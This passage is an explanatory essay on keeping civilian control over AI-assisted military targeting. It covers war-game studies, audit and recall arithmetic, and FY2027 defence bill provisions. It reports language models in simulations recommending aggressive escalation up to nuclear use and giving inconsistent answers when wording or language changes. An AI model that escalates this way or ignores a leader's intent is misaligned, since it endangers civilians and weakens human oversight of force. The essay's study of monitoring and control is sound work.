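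These results are weak evidence of how often a model would start a nuclear war if a government put it in charge. Nobody dies in a simulation, and the available actions and the way a game ends can make players more likely to choose some actions. Both studies also need a comparison with humans, like the one Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made in an earlier experiment using a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national security experts, and that the models' answers changed significantly when the scenario did. Models newer than those Payne tested may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

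The experiments matter more for the smaller task of filling gaps in a leader's instructions. If the bridge rule doesn't mention peace talks, a model that recommends targets still has to decide how much weight to give them, and a tendency never to accommodate an opponent could lead it to undervalue the reasons for sparing the bridge. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Sensitivity to wording is an equally practical problem. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked models open questions about a military crisis and found that the answers were often inconsistent, even when the wording changed only slightly.

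The language of the question may also affect a model's recommendations. All of Payne's simulations were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained. Allies who put the same rule to the same model in different languages might get different recommendations.

A minister can reduce these risks by having staff test the rule on past targets, including some from weeks when the politics changed, and reword the rule several times to see whether the model's recommendations stay the same. These tests would show only how the model handles surprises that have already happened, so the minister also needs to be able to take the permission back when new ones arise.

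### Watching an agent

Before leaders can take authority back, they have to know that something has gone wrong. The best-known theory of how civilian leaders find out is in *Armed Servants* (2003) by Peter Feaver, who also defends civilians' "right to be wrong". The book borrows a model from economics in which a principal hires an agent but cannot see everything the agent does. Civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent.

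In Feaver's terms, an agent "works" when he does what the civilians would want if they knew what the officers know, and "shirks" when he follows other preferences, however much effort he makes. A general who spends 18 hours a day bombing ministries is shirking if the president wanted him to bomb tanks.

Officers compare what they would gain by going their own way with the punishment they expect. In simplified form, they do what civilians want when:

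gain from going their own way < chance of detection × cost of punishment

Closer monitoring raises the chance of detection, but it takes civilian leaders' time and can slow the work. Leaders can choose officers they trust, wait for complaints from journalists or rival services, audit a sample of decisions, or make the decisions themselves. Approving individual targets, as leaders did in Kosovo, is the most intrusive form of monitoring.

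Feaver used the theory to challenge Samuel Huntington's account of the Cold War. In Feaver's view, American civilians monitored officers closely rather than leaving them alone as Huntington recommended, and officers mostly did what civilians wanted because they expected punishment if they did not. Critics object that this makes officers sound like reluctant employees and gives too little weight to duty. Officers are unobserved most of the time, and those who believe in civilian control may obey anyway.

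Feaver's theory fits software badly, because threatening a program with dismissal has no effect. When Maven recommends a school as a target, the cause is a false entry or a bad setting. The people around the program are still agents in Feaver's sense. A commander who wants more strikes has a reason to lower the score at which the program accepts an identification, and a minister who never looks at the settings will not find out. Monitoring therefore has to detect both unintentional faults in the software and choices that its users do not want to explain.

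The first step is to keep a record of each strike that shows which rule permitted it, who approved it, what the software recommended, and which version and settings were in use. The version and settings are easy to leave out, but without them an investigator who reruns the program six months later may get a different answer and never learn why.

Auditors can then check a random sample of strikes. If they draw 20 of the 342 each day, they have about a 6 per cent chance of catching a single breach, a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50. Random audits are therefore likely to find a unit that habitually stretches the rule, but could easily miss one terrible strike.

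Alarms work better for catching a terrible strike, because journalists, aid groups and soldiers who saw what happened have reason to report it. These reports cost the government nothing. But much goes unreported in places that reporters cannot reach, and an enemy will raise false alarms to get the bombing stopped. An alarm also has to reach someone able to act on it, and someone has to finish the investigation. In late November 2026, the Pentagon had still published no findings on the February strike on the Minab school.

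### Eighty-six strikes late

Suppose the minister in the example decides to stop all strikes because of the peace offer. News of the offer takes an hour to reach the minister's office, advisers argue for two hours, and the order takes two more to go through headquarters to the squadrons. Aircraft already on their way take another hour to turn back. At 342 strikes a day, forces would carry out about 86 strikes in those six hours.

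| Time needed for a recall | Strikes at 342 a day | Strikes at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 14 | 42 |
| 6 hours | 86 | 250 |
| 24 hours | 342 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column uses the pace of strikes on the first day in Iran. Both columns assume an even flow of strikes, so if a recall were issued just before a large raid, many more strikes could happen before it took effect than the table suggests.

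The minister may only want to stop the strikes on bridges. If these are 2 per cent of the total, a six-hour delay in stopping them means that one or two bridges are hit, rather than 86 targets of all kinds, although one could be the bridge that the delegates need. A narrow recall also does less military harm, because attacks on launchers and support for troops under fire can continue. It works only if staff can quickly find every planned strike it covers.

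Political limits on targets can fail even in a slow campaign. In Baghdad in 1991, the order to spare the bridges was not applied to the list of secondary targets. Software that keeps a single list could prevent that mistake, but it could also spread another error to every unit at once.

Much of the six hours is avoidable. A government can name an official who may order a temporary stop at any hour, without waiting for the advisers to agree. It can then require the minister to confirm or lift the stop within a fixed time. It can also send the order straight to every unit and have each one acknowledge it. The order needs a secure code to prevent the enemy from sending false ones.

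The only way to know the recall time is to measure it. A headquarters could order a stop without warning during an exercise and count the simulated strikes that still go ahead. If 86 go ahead and the minister can accept only ten, the staff must either speed up the recall or slow the strikes. If the recall takes six hours, staying within that limit means carrying out no more than 40 strikes a day.

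A recall cannot be the main safeguard for weapons that may lose their radio links. An expiry time works without any message, which is another reason to keep permissions short. But commanders may lose permission in the middle of an attack because a minister is on an aeroplane, so someone has to be available to renew it.

Leaders have often taken authority back. NATO restricted the hours for bombing bridges after the market-day strike at Nis, and Israel's high command halved its limit on civilian casualties in strikes on junior fighters a month into the war in Gaza. But both acted after many civilians had died. Tightening a rule before any disaster is harder, because a leader can be blamed if a launcher escapes but gets no credit for strikes the rule prevented.

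### What Congress has proposed

American law could supply some of the records and alarms. Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act, and both chambers' drafts for 2027 include rules on military AI. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees the two bills as largely an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes about the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. In Feaver's terms, American officers have two civilian principals, the president and Congress, and Congress is trying to watch both the officers and the president.

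The Senate's version is much more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association, Section 1647 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) largely follows a proposal by two Democratic senators that the Republican majority accepted. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would mostly require the Pentagon to write new policy, with a list of what it must contain.

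| | House committee text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Policy must make systems auditable | Data and logic behind target selection, and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after the strike |
| Intervention | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | A way to intervene or stop the weapon at every stage, "when appropriate given system design" |
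| Incident reports | A program to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central store of failures and near misses, including wrongly selected targets that nobody struck |
| Target-selection software | Covers planning, target development, choice of weapons and recommendations | Covers software that helps to validate or acquire a target, decide on an attack or set its details |
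| Who is responsible | "human commanders or operators" | "human commanders and operators" |

The House text covers earlier stages of the process than the Senate text does. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change" because existing policy concentrates on weapons. He says a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members know different things and can disagree, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan. The Senate text would cover software that confirms a target is valid. A program that only ranks possible targets weeks earlier might not be covered, even though its ranking can determine much of what the approver sees.

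The Senate text is stronger on records and near misses. It would model the incident store on aviation, where pilots report close calls so that others can learn from them, and let operators raise concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal. But the store would collect cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement. A strike on the delegates' bridge would comply with both, so it might never count as an incident unless the defence secretary added a category for it, even if it were the most politically damaging strike of the war.

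The Senate's safeguards also have wide exceptions. The requirements for records and intervention apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The section exempts supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks, which makes sense for missile defence. Under a more troubling clause, nothing in the section should prevent the rapid development and deployment of AI systems in a crisis or war, which is when the records would matter most. A commander in a hurry would probably read that clause broadly, although a lawyer could read it as protecting only the purchase of new systems.

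The bill assigns testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. That could leave the office with too few staff to do much to raise the chance of detection.

Both drafts require human judgment or human responsibility, but neither the Senate's two sections on autonomous weapons and human oversight nor the House wording on command responsibility requires a civilian to approve a target. The Senate text defines the decision to engage as one made by "a human official with weapons release authority", who could be a president or a captain. A campaign could comply in full even if officers approved all 13,000 targets and no politician saw any of them.

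The Senate text might even reduce civilian influence over which weapons exist. The Pentagon's current directive requires the under secretary for policy to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Bill Sponsor's copy of the bill assigns both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defence secretary picks, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It does not name the policy official, whose job is closest to diplomacy, as a reviewer. Another section of the bill requires weapons to comply with the directive, which could preserve that official's role, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

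There are far too many targets for Congress to require presidential approval of each one, and a president would probably argue that such a law interferes with the powers of the commander-in-chief. Congress could instead require, for example, that a named civilian sign off on each target class, casualty threshold and limit on autonomy, and that the record of every strike show which signature covered it. After a disaster, investigators would then know whether the civilian had permitted that kind of strike or an officer had exceeded the permission.

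None of these proposals was law by mid-October. The House had passed its bill by 22 July (GovInfo, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The next day, senators withdrew a motion to take up their committee's bill (BillTrack50). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. The two chambers must agree on one text, so any of these provisions could change or disappear.

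The laws Congress has passed so far mostly entitle it to be informed afterwards. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon, and to give the reason and duration. Earlier acts require annual reports on such weapons and notice of changes to the directive. At the Iran pace, American forces would strike more than 10,000 targets in 30 days. The new weapon might account for only a few of those strikes, but Congress could learn of the waiver after most of them had taken place.

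Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after a year or two so that Congress has to review them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but that the difficulty will be loosening the restrictions in time as the software improves. An expiry date would help with that, but the safeguards would lapse if Congress could not agree on new ones.

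### Someone to hand it back to

A leader who loses confidence in the software can order the armed forces to stop using it, but people would then have to do its work. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven did the work of a targeting cell that once needed more than 2,000. If that is a fair guide, the same 20 people without Maven could handle about 1 per cent as many targets, or three or four a day instead of 342. The leader would have to nearly stop the campaign or keep using software they no longer trusted.

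This weakens the leader's position well before any crisis. In Feaver's theory, an agent takes monitoring seriously when punishment is believable, and a threat to switch off the software is hard to believe if the armed forces cannot fight without it. A threat to drop the company that makes it is hard to believe for the same reason. Earlier staffs were easier to correct because a general could dismiss one bad analyst and keep the other 1,999.

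The Senate bill would require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets, assess threats and carry out attacks manually, for times when autonomous systems are unavailable or unreliable. It also calls for a study of which skills soldiers lose when they rely on AI, and how long they take to recover them. The Pentagon would have to send Congress a first report one year after the act became law and the long-term results after three years, by which time many of the analysts who learned to build a target file without software will have left.

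Armed forces could run a headquarters without its targeting software for one day a month and count how many files the staff can complete properly. A minister could use that count to estimate how much of the campaign could continue if authority were taken back. Raising the number would mean paying for analysts whose work, for the rest of the month, software could mostly do faster.
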